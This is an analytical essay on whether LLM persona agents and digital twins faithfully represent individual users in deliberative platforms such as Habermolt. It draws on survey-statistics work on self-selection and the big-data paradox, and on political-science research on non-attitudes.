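A mismatch between the agents' totals and the human totals refutes fidelity only if the comparison is with the users' own answers to the same question, not the public's. If only some users answered, or if they answered weeks earlier, a small gap could also come from sampling error or from users changing their minds. An operator who has each user's answer, linked to that user by name, has no reason to compare only totals, because the same data allow a paired test of each agent's answer against its own user's.

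Agents can also come closer to the human distribution while becoming less faithful to their users. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* describes an attempt to adjust digital twins' answers to a personality questionnaire to match the human distribution. The adjustment consistently lowered the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented.

Ahn and colleagues found something similar when they compared a model before and after other researchers had trained it further on participants' earlier answers. The typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model captured less of how people differed on particular questions, down from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation around the average answers. Its predicted averages also became less accurate, so the training improved only the spread of the distribution.

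The European Social Survey offers little evidence that simulations that match aggregate results are more likely to match individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that individual-level recovery in the survey's eleventh round was negligible and had no association with aggregate recovery. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), the average correlation between simulated and real respondents within a country was 0.027, compared with the 0.210 typically reached by a simple regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position.

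### Average effects without individuals

Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of success separately in September 2026. They wanted to know whether digital twins could replace some of the participants in a behavioural study. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of survey answers from 2,058 Americans and from a digital twin of each. To produce a twin's answers, GPT-4.1-mini received a text description of the participant but not the answer it had to predict.

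From this dataset, Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 classic experiments on human judgement, each comparing two versions of a task. The effect is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by a typical standard deviation within a version. If the twins' effect is close to the human effect, the twins have reproduced the result for the group.

To find out whether the twins also knew which people gave which answers, Wang and colleagues used a residualised correlation:

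ρ = Corr(*Y* − E[*Y* | *T*], *Ŷ* − E[*Ŷ* | *T*])

*Y* is a participant's answer, *Ŷ* is the twin's answer and *T* is the version of the task. The calculation subtracts the human average for that version from each participant's answer and the twins' average for it from each twin's answer, then correlates the differences. A high value means that participants who answer above the human average tend to have twins who answer above the twins' average. A value of zero means that the twins' answers have no linear relation to how participants differ from the human average.

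The subtraction is needed because a change of version can shift people's and twins' answers in the same direction. In the framing experiment, which describes outcomes as gains in one version and losses in the other, the human effect was 0.761 and the twins' effect was 0.941. If half the participants saw each version, these effects alone would produce an ordinary correlation of about 0.15, even if the twins' answers reflected nothing about individuals. The residualised correlation was 0.003.

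The table gives this result and five others.

| Experiment | Difference between the versions | Human effect | Twins' effect | Residualised correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Outcomes described as losses or gains | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.003 |
| Willingness to accept or pay | Price to give something up or to get it | 1.682 | 1.351 | 0.072 |
| Anchoring | High or low number before an estimate of a redwood's height | 0.925 | 0.119 | −0.008 |
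| Sunk cost | Earlier spending present or absent | −0.620 | 0.908 | 0.000 |
| Myside bias | A policy scenario or its ideological mirror image | 0.344 | 0.175 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance | Benefit stated as 98% or as 500 lives | 0.224 | −0.040 | 0.260 |

In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the direction of the human effect and came fairly close to its size. But a participant's twin barely predicted whether that participant would give a higher or lower answer than others who saw the same version.

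The median residualised correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, and ten of the 12 correlations were below 0.10 in absolute value. In one of those ten experiments, all the twins that saw the same version gave the same answer, so the correlation is undefined and is counted as zero in the median.

Proportion dominance is the reverse case. It had the highest residualised correlation, 0.260, but the twins' effect pointed in the wrong direction. This can happen if the twins' answers to one version are all too low by a similar amount, which makes the group average wrong but preserves some information about who answers higher than whom. The framing twins would do better on a distribution test, although the proportion dominance twins' answers carried more information about their own humans. Even that correlation was weak, accounting for less than 7% of the variation.

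Wang and colleagues then applied prediction-powered inference, a method that corrects model predictions using a smaller set of human answers. The twins could not make up for a missing tenth of the original human sample in any of the 12 experiments.

These experiments are a hard test for a persona agent. A description of someone's personality and finances may be little help in predicting how a high number affects their guess about a redwood. Human answers are also noisy, which limits the correlation any twin could reach. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that these well-known experiments were in the model's training data, in which case the model could have reproduced some of the average effects without using the descriptions.

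### Newer models

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test that should have suited the agents better. In an earlier study, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans had rated how warmly they felt towards each party and how evolved and civilised it was, and had guessed how the other party would answer. Both sides overestimated the other's hostility, by between 24 and 38 points on the four measures. Party membership is directly relevant to such answers, and the models received each respondent's party along with ideology, age, education and other details.

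The test covered six models, an older and a newer one from each of three families.

| Older and newer model | Average error on the four group results, in points | Mean residualised correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 | 44.8, 23.3 | 0.190, 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout | 80.4, 69.4 | 0.017, 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0, 15.8 | 0.195, 0.187 |

In every family, the newer model came closer to the group results, but the match to individuals improved less consistently. GPT-5.4 had roughly half the group error of GPT-4.1-mini, but its correlation with individuals' answers was only slightly higher, and on one of the four measures both models had the same correlation, 0.256. The newer Qwen model had a slightly lower correlation than the older one. Anyone choosing a model by its group results would have picked Qwen3.8, although GPT-5.4 matched individuals best.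 Even GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.222 accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

Other researchers have tried newer models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human effects, the most of any model tested. Across the models, most correlations with individual answers were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

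Ahn and colleagues carried out the shuffle on real data. They took twins' predictions for 1,728 people on 133 questions, subtracted the average human answer to each question, and correlated the remaining differences. The squared correlation was 4.44%. They then reassigned each participant's predictions to another participant in the same study and repeated this 10,000 times, and the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036%. So the twins contained some information about their own humans, but not much. These predictions came from GPT-4.1, and the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

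Political opinions may be easier to predict than most of these answers. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins explained 13.4% of the variation in people's answers around the average. On 29 other questions, they explained 0.4%. Agents in a deliberation will mostly face policy questions, so the framing result probably understates what they can do, though most of the variation remained unexplained even on those questions.

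### When correct totals are enough

Someone might reply that a group decision doesn't need faithful individual agents as long as the totals are right. Political scientists have had a similar argument about legislatures. Earlier studies had compared members of the US Congress with their own constituencies. Weissberg (1978), in *Collective vs. Dyadic Representation in Congress*, called this dyadic representation and proposed asking instead whether Congress as a whole represents the American people. A citizen whose own representative votes against her wishes may still get the policy she wants because other members vote for it. Weissberg concluded that citizens are probably better represented than the member-by-member comparisons suggest.

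Weissberg also suggested that if a representative "votes right" on a key issue, it may not matter to the citizen whether this happened by chance. On that view, a user has no complaint against a randomly assigned agent that happens to share her opinion.

The reply is correct for a single majority vote, such as a simple count on the rent increase. Majority rule with equal votes is what social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, calls anonymous, because swapping ballots between voters cannot change the result. The operator needs correct totals, agents that only vote, and a rule that ignores who cast each vote.

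Some decisions can also stay the same when the totals are wrong. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examined what would happen if AI stand-ins voted for people who had abstained. Inaccurate predictions of individual votes did not significantly change which options won under voting methods meant to distribute influence more fairly, but the outcome could be much more vulnerable under the standard majority method. An operator could therefore get the right decision from poor agents because of the voting method.

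Correct totals are not enough when the voting rule keeps track of individuals. Perpetual voting rules balance influence among voters over a series of decisions, for example by giving more weight to people who have often lost. Suppose 60 of 100 users favour a proposal and 40 oppose it, and the opponents' votes count double because they lost the previous vote. With faithful agents, the proposal fails by 80 to 60. If the same 100 answers are assigned to the agents at random, the agents still split 60 to 40, but on average 24 of the 40 double votes go in favour and the proposal passes by 84 to 56.

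*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes agents for this setting that learn absent voters' preferences from their past votes. In its tests, absences made voters' influence less equal. The agents made it more equal again and shortened the periods in which minority voters got nothing they wanted. But an agent can help its own voter this way only if it correctly predicts what that particular voter wants. If it predicts wrongly, the influence that the voting rule gives the voter as compensation goes toward something the voter doesn't want.

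Even when totals are enough, relying on them changes what the operator is claiming. Ahn and colleagues argue that the validation needed depends on the claim, because estimating a population average does not require an accurate prediction for every person, but predicting a specific person's answers does require one for that person. If the operator claims only that the agents reproduced the users' collective verdict, correct totals support the claim. But 100 unnamed ballots marked 60 to 40, or a poll with the same result, would support it equally well without any user having an agent.

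Weissberg's citizen can benefit from the votes of legislators she never elected because they do not claim to speak as her, whereas a persona agent speaks as its user, often under her name. An operator who defends the agents by pointing to their totals may be right about the decision, but that defence gives a user who opposes the proposal no reason to accept "in favour" as her own answer.

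## Users who were not selected at random

The examples so far did not consider how users come to join a platform. On a real platform, users are people who heard about it, liked the idea of an agent that speaks for them and took the time to tell the agent what they think. An operator who compares the users' agents with a census or an opinion poll must assume, as the organisers of an assembly do, that chance has made the group similar to the population in the attributes nobody measured. Selection by lottery gives this assumption some support, but open sign-up gives it none because the users select themselves.

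### No known chance of inclusion

Organisers who post 30,000 invitations to random addresses know each address's chance of receiving one. Once the replies are in, they can also calculate each volunteer's chance of a seat. The only unknown is the chance that an invited person volunteers.

The operator of an open platform doesn't know a person's chance of getting through any step of recruitment. Some users followed a link in a newsletter, others joined because a friend or a campaign group told them to, and most of the public never heard of the platform. Nobody has a list of the people who could have joined and didn't, so the operator can't calculate a response rate or ask those people why they didn't join.

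Statisticians call a group of people who were not selected at random a non-probability sample. In *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, Chen, Li and Wu (2018) explain what is needed to draw conclusions about a population from such a sample. They estimate each person's chance of joining by comparing the sample with a survey of the public, as Flanigan and colleagues do for assembly volunteers. They then weight the answers, so that a user with a one-in-50 chance of joining counts for 50 people.

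The method depends on three assumptions. People with the same measured traits must be equally likely to join whatever their opinion:

P(joins | traits, opinion) = P(joins | traits)

Everyone must also have some chance of joining, and people must join independently of one another once their traits are taken into account. Users who recruit their friends violate the independence assumption, and the other two assumptions are no more likely to hold.

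### What weights and quotas can repair

Suppose half the public has a degree, but 80% of a platform's users do. Suppose also that graduates are more likely than non-graduates to support a certain proposal, and that in both groups, supporters were more likely than opponents to join the platform.

| | Share of public | Share of users | Support in the public | Support among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
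| Graduates | 50% | 80% | 60% | 66% |
| Non-graduates | 50% | 20% | 40% | 46% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 62% |

The users are 12 points more favourable than the public. If the operator weights their answers so that graduates and non-graduates each count for half, support falls to 0.5 × 66% + 0.5 × 46% = 56%. Weighting removes the six points that came from having too many graduates. The other six remain because the users in each group differ from other people with the same level of education.

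Quotas have the same limit. If the operator admitted equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates from the people who signed up, 56% of those admitted would support the proposal. A quota also needs enough people to fill it. Flanigan and colleagues report that only four of the roughly 1,700 volunteers for Climate Assembly UK were "not at all concerned" about climate change, too few to fill that group's proportional share of 6.5 of the 110 seats.

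Some people would never let a language model speak for them, so their chance of joining the platform is zero. Weighting cannot correct for their absence, because the platform has no users like them whose answers could count for more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover such cases. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) addresses a different problem by letting the chance of joining depend on the opinion itself. It assumes a particular mathematical form for that dependence and still requires everyone to have some chance of joining.

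Weights are also easier to apply to an estimate than to a decision. Spada and Peixoto point out that each assembly member's vote counts equally, so reweighting the votes would require a different idea of what makes a decision legitimate. In the example above, a non-graduate's agent would need four times the voting weight of a graduate's agent, so if it misstated its user's opinion, the mistake would also carry four times the weight.

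### Two differences that can cancel

Weights and quotas deal with the difference between the users and the public. The agents may also differ from their users, and a comparison of the agents with the public adds the two differences together:

agents − public = (users − public) + (agents − users)

Suppose again that 50% of the public, 62% of the users and 50% of the agents support the proposal. The users are 12 points above the public and the agents are 12 points below the users, so the differences cancel. The agents pass the population test with a perfect score, although at least 12% of them misstate their users' opinions. If every agent were faithful, 62% would support the proposal and the agents would fail the test by 12 points. Weighting them by education would lower the figure to 56%, and they would still fail.

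Matching the public is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fidelity.

The two errors have some tendency to cancel. When a model has little information about a user, a sensible guess is whatever people in general tend to think. If the model predicts public opinion well, its guesses will move the agents' answers away from those of their unusual users and towards the public's. In the extreme case, each agent could flip a coin. The agents of 10,000 users would then split almost evenly, just like the public, and about half of them would disagree with their own users.

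An operator could also produce the cancellation on purpose, by adjusting the agents until their totals match a national poll. If the agents were all faithful initially, this adjustment would make at least 12 in every 100 misrepresent their users.

A failed test is just as hard to interpret. If 62% of the agents support the proposal and 50% of the public does, the agents may be faithful to users who support it more than the public does. Or the users may be evenly split, like the public, and at least 12% of the agents may be wrong. The operator can't tell which is true without the users' own answers.

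### How far users can differ from the public

A very slight tendency for supporters to join more often than opponents is enough to make users unrepresentative. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the difference between the average in a sample and the average in its population:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between joining the sample and holding the opinion. The sample's share of the population is *f*, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population, which is 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. The formula is exact whether or not the sample is random.

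Suppose 10,000 people in a city of a million have agents, the city is evenly split on a question, and the correlation between joining and supporting the proposal is 0.01. Then *f* is 0.01 and the error is 0.01 × √99 × 0.5, or about 5 percentage points. Researchers would usually dismiss a correlation this small. It means that about 1.1% of supporters joined (5,500 of 500,000), compared with about 0.9% of opponents (4,500 of 500,000). The 12-point difference in the earlier example would require joining rates of 1.24% and 0.76%, a correlation of about 0.024.

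Meng also gives a formula for the size of the random sample that would typically be as inaccurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

For the 10,000 users, this comes to about 101. An operator who treated these users as a random sample would report 55% support, with a margin of error of one percentage point, when true support is 50%.

Adding users doesn't necessarily make them more representative. If the platform expanded to 100,000 users by attracting 11% of supporters and 9% of opponents, the users would still split 55 to 45, but the reported margin of error would shrink to about 0.3 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong conclusion.

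The correlation can't be estimated from the sample alone, since everybody in it joined. Researchers can calculate it only when they learn the true figure from another source, such as an election result. From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400.

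### A large survey that was wrong

Survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination could also be checked, because US authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys from the first five months of 2021 with the official count.

The largest of the vaccination surveys, by Delphi and Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. According to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021), it estimated that 70% of adults had received a first dose by the end of May, when the official figure was 53%. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey overestimated uptake by 14 to 20 percentage points, allowing for a 5% error in the official count. They also calculated that its effective sample size in April was below ten.

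A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks produced an estimate that was 14 points too high. A survey by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses per wave, was far more accurate, and its 95% confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

For the two large surveys, Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and the Census Bureau invited a random sample of the households for which it had a phone number or email address. The surveys' estimates were still wrong because of whom they could reach and who replied. Ipsos, by contrast, had recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no connection at home. A persona platform with open sign-up doesn't even invite people at random.

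Weighting did not correct the errors in the large surveys either. The Delphi–Facebook survey did not weight its answers by education or race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by both, but its estimates were still far off.

These errors were discovered because vaccinations are recorded. There is no comparable record of what a city's residents think about a rent increase, so the operator of an equally skewed platform would need a good independent poll to discover the problem.

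Even a good poll would reveal only part of the error in the agents' totals. Meng notes that the formula applies when the recorded answers can be trusted. If the operator records the agents' answers, the formula accounts for the difference between the users and the public, but the difference between the agents and their users has to be measured separately.

### When agents choose their discussions

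Users select themselves by signing up, and a second selection can follow when agents join discussions. On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues studied, an agent acting on its own joins a discussion only if the model rates its information about the user as sufficient. At the time of the study, the platform had 159 agents and 140 deliberations, with 2,404 opinions in total, or about 17 opinions per deliberation.

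The agents in a discussion about rents may belong mostly to users who have mentioned housing to them, perhaps because those users' rent has just gone up. Weights calculated for the platform's users as a whole would not correct for this, so the operator would need to calculate separate weights for each discussion.

Differences in which agents take part can also cancel differences in who has an agent. Suppose a platform has 100 users, 62 of whom support a proposal, while the public is evenly split. The opponents have talked to their agents about the issue more than the supporters have, so the agents of 31 supporters and 31 opponents join the discussion. These agents are all faithful, but their even split matches the public's only because supporters were more likely to have an agent and opponents' agents were more likely to take part.

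If the operator compared these agents with all 100 users, the agents would appear wrong by 12 points. A fair test would compare them only with the 62 users whose agents joined.

### Assemblies also rely on volunteers

A defender of persona agents could reply that citizens' assemblies have the same problem, since only about 4% of the people invited typically accept. On this view, if volunteers are good enough for an assembly, they should be good enough for a platform.

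Studies of assemblies support much of this reply. In *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, Fabre, Apouey and colleagues asked the convention's members and the general population the same questions. They found the members broadly representative, though apparently somewhat more favourable to climate policies at the start.

*Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) describes a large field experiment in Austria on invitations to a citizens' assembly. Under the standard invitation rules, participants differed from the population in locus of control, the extent to which people believe their own actions determine what happens to them. No census records this trait, and it could easily affect what someone thinks the government should do.

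A match with the census doesn't show that random selection balanced an assembly's other characteristics. But random invitations still limit an organised group's share of the volunteers in a way that open sign-up can't. Suppose a campaign has 5,000 committed supporters in a city of a million. On an open platform with 10,000 other users, all 5,000 could sign up and make up a third of the total. If organisers instead sent invitations to 30,000 random residents, only about 150 would reach the campaign's supporters. If all 150 accepted, along with 4% of the other people invited, supporters would make up about 11% of the volunteers, which is far more than their 0.5% share of the population but much less than a third.

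A lottery also makes self-selection easier to study. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared the members of an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality with volunteers who had not been selected and with a sample of the population. Comparing the members with the unselected volunteers helps to isolate the assembly's effect, because both groups had volunteered. Comparing the unselected volunteers with the population sample shows how volunteers differ from the general population. A platform that gives an agent to everyone who signs up has no unselected volunteers.

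The reply therefore has some force against anyone who accepts assemblies and objects to persona agents only because their users are volunteers. But it doesn't show that the agents represent those users faithfully. If 62% of an assembly's members support a proposal that half the public supports, the assembly is off by 12 points, but each member has still voted for what they want. On a platform, the users can differ from the public in the same way, and the agents can also be wrong about what their users want.

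### Drawing users by lot first

Organisers could combine the two methods by sending random invitations and holding a lottery within quotas as usual, then giving each person selected an agent that would interview them and attend in their place. Anthis and colleagues mention government-run citizens' assemblies as one place where agents could be used.

This would solve much of the selection problem. A campaign could no longer sign up all its supporters, and the organisers would know each volunteer's chance of selection. The panel could also be much larger, because agents need no travel or free weekends. With 1,000 members instead of 40, the margin of error from random sampling would fall from about 15 percentage points to about 3. The organisers would have to send every agent to every discussion, because letting agents choose which to join would bring back a selection problem.

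Refusals would remain a problem. Some people who can't spare several weekends might accept the invitation if an agent could attend for them, while others might refuse because they don't want software to speak for them. The organisers would still have to find out how the people who accept differ from those who decline.

If the users did resemble the public, a large mismatch between the agents and the public in a population test would be stronger evidence that some agents were unfaithful, because it would be hard to attribute to unusual users.

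A match between the agents' vote totals and the public's would still not show that the agents represent their users faithfully. If the public were evenly split on a proposal and the lottery drew 500 supporters and 500 opponents, the totals would match even if all 1,000 agents voted against their users' wishes.

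## Opinions given by the user and opinions supplied by the model

An assembly member's vote expresses her own opinion, but a persona agent's vote may express the user's opinion, the model's, or some mixture of the two.

Suppose the tenants' committee has to decide whether tenants will pay for a new lift through higher rent for ten years or a single charge now. The tenant's agent votes for higher rent. This could have happened in four ways.

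| Origin of the opinion | What the tenant told her agent | What the agent submits |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "Put it on the rent, as long as the increase ends after ten years." | The same words |
| Paraphrased | The same | "I support a rent increase." |
| Inferred | Nothing about the lift, but that she has hardly any savings | "I prefer higher rent because I couldn't afford a single charge." |
| Generated | Nothing relevant, and she has no opinion on the question | "I prefer higher rent because it spreads the cost fairly." |

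An opinion is elicited if the user stated it on the question at issue, and a paraphrase is a report of an elicited opinion. The inferred and generated opinions are synthesised, meaning that a model produced them for the user on a question she did not answer. The vote is the same in all four cases, so counting votes cannot distinguish them. The wording doesn't help much either, because a model can write a generated opinion as confidently as a stated one.

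Some systems rely on opinions that users give, as in the experiments of Anthis and colleagues, where each agent interviewed its user about the topic before the discussion began. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, agents that were told their respondent's real answer mostly took that side. When agents were not told this answer, the share in favour of resuming a construction project ranged from 29% to 89%, compared with 57% of the real panel.

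### Paraphrases and inferences

A paraphrase can misrepresent a user even when she has stated her opinion clearly. The paraphrase in the table omits the tenant's condition, which turns a temporary increase into a permanent one. The omission doesn't change her vote, but the condition may be the most useful thing she said if the other agents are looking for a compromise. An operator who has kept her original words can find this kind of error by comparing them with the paraphrase.

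An inference also depends on the tenant's opinions fitting together in the way the model expects. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) uses the term "constraint" for how well we can predict a person's other attitudes from one we know, and argues that constraint was much weaker among the general public than among politicians. A legislator known for cutting taxes and balancing budgets would probably oppose more spending on welfare. But among American adults, those who wanted more welfare services tended to be the keenest on cutting taxes. An agent that inferred from an adult's support for tax cuts that they opposed welfare spending would often have been wrong.

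Converse thought that people learn which opinions go together largely by following politics, which most people do only a little. A language model has presumably been trained on far more political argument than the people it represents have read, so the opinions it supplies for them may be more orderly than their own. There is some evidence of this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites one study in which simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions, and another in which models answered "too consistently".

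A similar problem can arise when a user updates her agent. Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, and found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions fitted together closely. If the tenant tells her agent that she has lost confidence in the landlord, the agent may also revise her position on the lift, even though she would not.

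When the agent knows little that is relevant, it may give the model's usual answer instead of inferring the user's. According to *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), on half of the survey questions tested, models produced claims that agreed with the question whatever demographic profile they received.

An inferred opinion can still be right or wrong. If the tenant has a view about the lift that she hasn't mentioned, the operator can ask her what it is.

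### Users who have no opinion

A generated opinion is a harder case, because if the tenant has no opinion, it isn't clear what would make the agent's answer correct.

This may be common. Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. People's answers in the first interview also predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor.

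Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, on which fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion. It fitted less well for the other questions, where Converse allowed that a small group had genuinely changed their minds. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he named such unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

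A rough calculation shows how non-attitudes complicate the testing of agents. If a share *s* of people always repeat their answer and everyone else flips a coin, the share who give the same answer twice will be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. For that share to be 13 in 20, *s* has to be 0.3. If 100 such people have agents, and the agents are right about all 30 users with fixed opinions and match half of the other 70 by luck, they will agree with 65 users. That equals the users' own test-retest consistency, so by the usual standard the agents are as accurate as they could be, even though 70 of them have stated opinions for people who had none.

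Christopher Achen and others rejected Converse's explanation. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) summarises their argument that people have stable attitudes but vague questions make their answers fluctuate. On this view, the tenant has a true position, and a good agent might even report it more reliably than a single survey answer would.

Zaller and Feldman accept neither account. In the surveys they examined, only 45 to 55% of people gave the same answer six months later, and about 30% would have done so by chance. They argue that most people have conflicting thoughts about most political issues and answer according to whichever come to mind. One of their examples is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was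 also angry at people who cheated the welfare system, so he could not decide.

If answers depend on what comes to mind, a questionnaire can change them. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of respondents said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among respondents who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

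Psychologists have found the same thing with simple gambles. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of merely revealing them. In one experiment, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino compared two bets. The safer bet gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. They chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one. An agent that predicted a preference for the safer bet would be right about these gamblers' choices and wrong about their prices, and Slovic gives no reason to treat either as the true preference.

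An agent can influence its user's opinion through the questions it asks in the interview. Low and Duys describe a deliberation on their platform, Habermolt, about banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

If a tenant has no opinion about paying for the lift, her agent's answer could be counted as correct when it matches what she would say if asked. The operator could test this, and such answers are not entirely random. *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, a study of responses to questions about invented issues, found that people work out what the question probably means and then answer in their own terms. But the tenant's answer could change with the wording or the previous question, so the agent would be right or wrong only relative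 to a particular questionnaire.

The agent's opinion could also be compared with the one its user would reach after hearing the evidence and discussing it. Assemblies ask their members to form such an opinion, but until the user has done so, she has no considered opinion to compare with the agent's.

The best answer is that she has no opinion, because it is the only one of the three that describes her as she is when the agent speaks. It also fits Converse's view that people without a belief on an issue should be set aside rather than placed on the scale. The drawback is that many agents might then have to abstain, which an operator who promised participation on every issue may not want.

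This doesn't hold agents to a higher standard than people, who often make up opinions on the spot. An assembly requires only that its members state their own opinions, even if they form them during the meeting. If the tenant makes up her mind there, she has still decided for herself, whereas a generated opinion comes from the model.

### How Habermolt produces opinions

On Habermolt, all four kinds of opinion can enter the same discussion. Under its instructions, the agent should be a good conversationalist and save to memory anything meaningful that its user says about her values.

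When a user sends her agent to a particular deliberation, the agent first interviews her in depth about the topic. The agent can also take part autonomously, looking through the open deliberations on a schedule that the user has set and writing its opinions from memory. Users can also connect an agent that they run elsewhere, perhaps with a different model.

The agent is instructed to write an opinion of two to four sentences that begins with a clear statement of the user's position, without hedging or presenting both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should say that it doesn't have a clear position. The platform therefore allows for users without an opinion, but it relies on the model to recognise them after the model has already judged that it has enough information to join. The ban on hedging also makes it difficult to represent somebody like Vincent Sartori, whose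 honest answer would give both sides.

Low and colleagues wanted to know whether autonomous opinions reflect users as faithfully as opinions that follow an interview on the topic. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were to one another, but did not compare them with users' own answers. They reasoned that agents expressing their users' individual views should sound less alike. They converted each opinion into a list of numbers and calculated cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which the lists point. A score of 1 means that the directions are identical.

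| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| Externally hosted agent | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

The autonomous opinions were more alike than those that followed an interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 autonomous opinions in one deliberation began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although all but one of the agents had a substantial memory of their user. Agents with longer memories tended to write opinions slightly more similar to the others (the correlation between memory length and similarity was 0.15).

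Low and colleagues suggest that an agent's opinions on a topic may come from the underlying model rather than from the information the agent has about its user. They doubt that a single model is responsible, because the externally hosted agents were just as similar to one another and presumably ran on a wider range of models.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Low and colleagues caution that diversity is an imperfect proxy for faithful representation, and that users with longer memories may be a narrower group. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions. Low and colleagues also argue that differences between users cannot explain the whole gap. That seems too strong, because users who ask for an interview on a topic probably care more about it and may already have more distinctive views. A better comparison would have the same agents write an opinion on the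 same question before and after interviewing their users.

Similar texts can also express different opinions. "Technical safety governance is essential" and "Technical safety governance is a distraction" start with the same four words. If the 54 users really do agree, their agents should sound alike. The average similarity is also a distribution test, so it would stay the same if the 54 opinions were shuffled among the users. The Habermolt figures are a reason to suspect that many opinions came from the model, but they can't show that any particular agent misrepresented its user.

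### Checking agents against their own answers

A platform operator might compare attitudes with a poll, as Climate Assembly UK did. If the operator asked the agents instead of their users to save a lot of time, the test would be circular, because the agents' answers would come from the same model and memories as the opinions being checked.

Suppose the tenant's agent has wrongly recorded that she has plenty of savings. It votes for the single charge, and when the operator asks whether she could afford a large bill, it answers yes. The vote and the answer are consistent with each other, but both are wrong.

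Quotas on attitudes that the agents report would have the same flaw. Suppose 200 users have agents, and 120 of the agents report that their users are very concerned about climate change. Only 80 of those 120 users are in fact very concerned, along with 10 of the 80 users whose agents did not report great concern. The organisers want a panel of 40 agents to match a poll in which 52% of the public is very concerned, so they pick 21 agents at random from those that report great concern and 19 from the rest. The panel matches the poll almost exactly, but on average only about 16 of the 40 agents' users would be very concerned (21 × 80/120 + 19 × 10/80). A stricter quota would not reveal the error, because the agents' reports would still satisfy it.

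Using another model as a judge doesn't necessarily show whether an agent faithfully represents its user. To measure how representative Habermolt's consensus statements were, Low and colleagues gave two other language models each agent's stored profile and opinion and asked them which of two statements suited that agent better. This fits their definition, under which a statement is representative if agents recognise it as their own. But if a profile misdescribes its user, a statement can score well by repeating the mistake.

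The operator can avoid circular reasoning only by checking the agent against information that did not pass through it, such as an answer from the user that the agent has never seen. One such test may not be enough for every topic, since agents that have represented their users' views on rents accurately may still misrepresent their views on the climate. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) finds the evidence on simulated opinions so mixed that it calls for rigorous validation of each new use.

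### Delegates and trustees

So far, an agent's answer has counted as correct if it matches what the user would say. Political theorists call a representative who works to this standard a delegate. A trustee instead does what she judges best for the people she represents. The choice between delegate and trustee matters especially when a user has no opinion. A tenant who has never thought about how to pay for the lift may still be better off with one of the two options. A delegate would have no opinion of the tenant's to report, but a trustee could work out which option would serve the tenant better.

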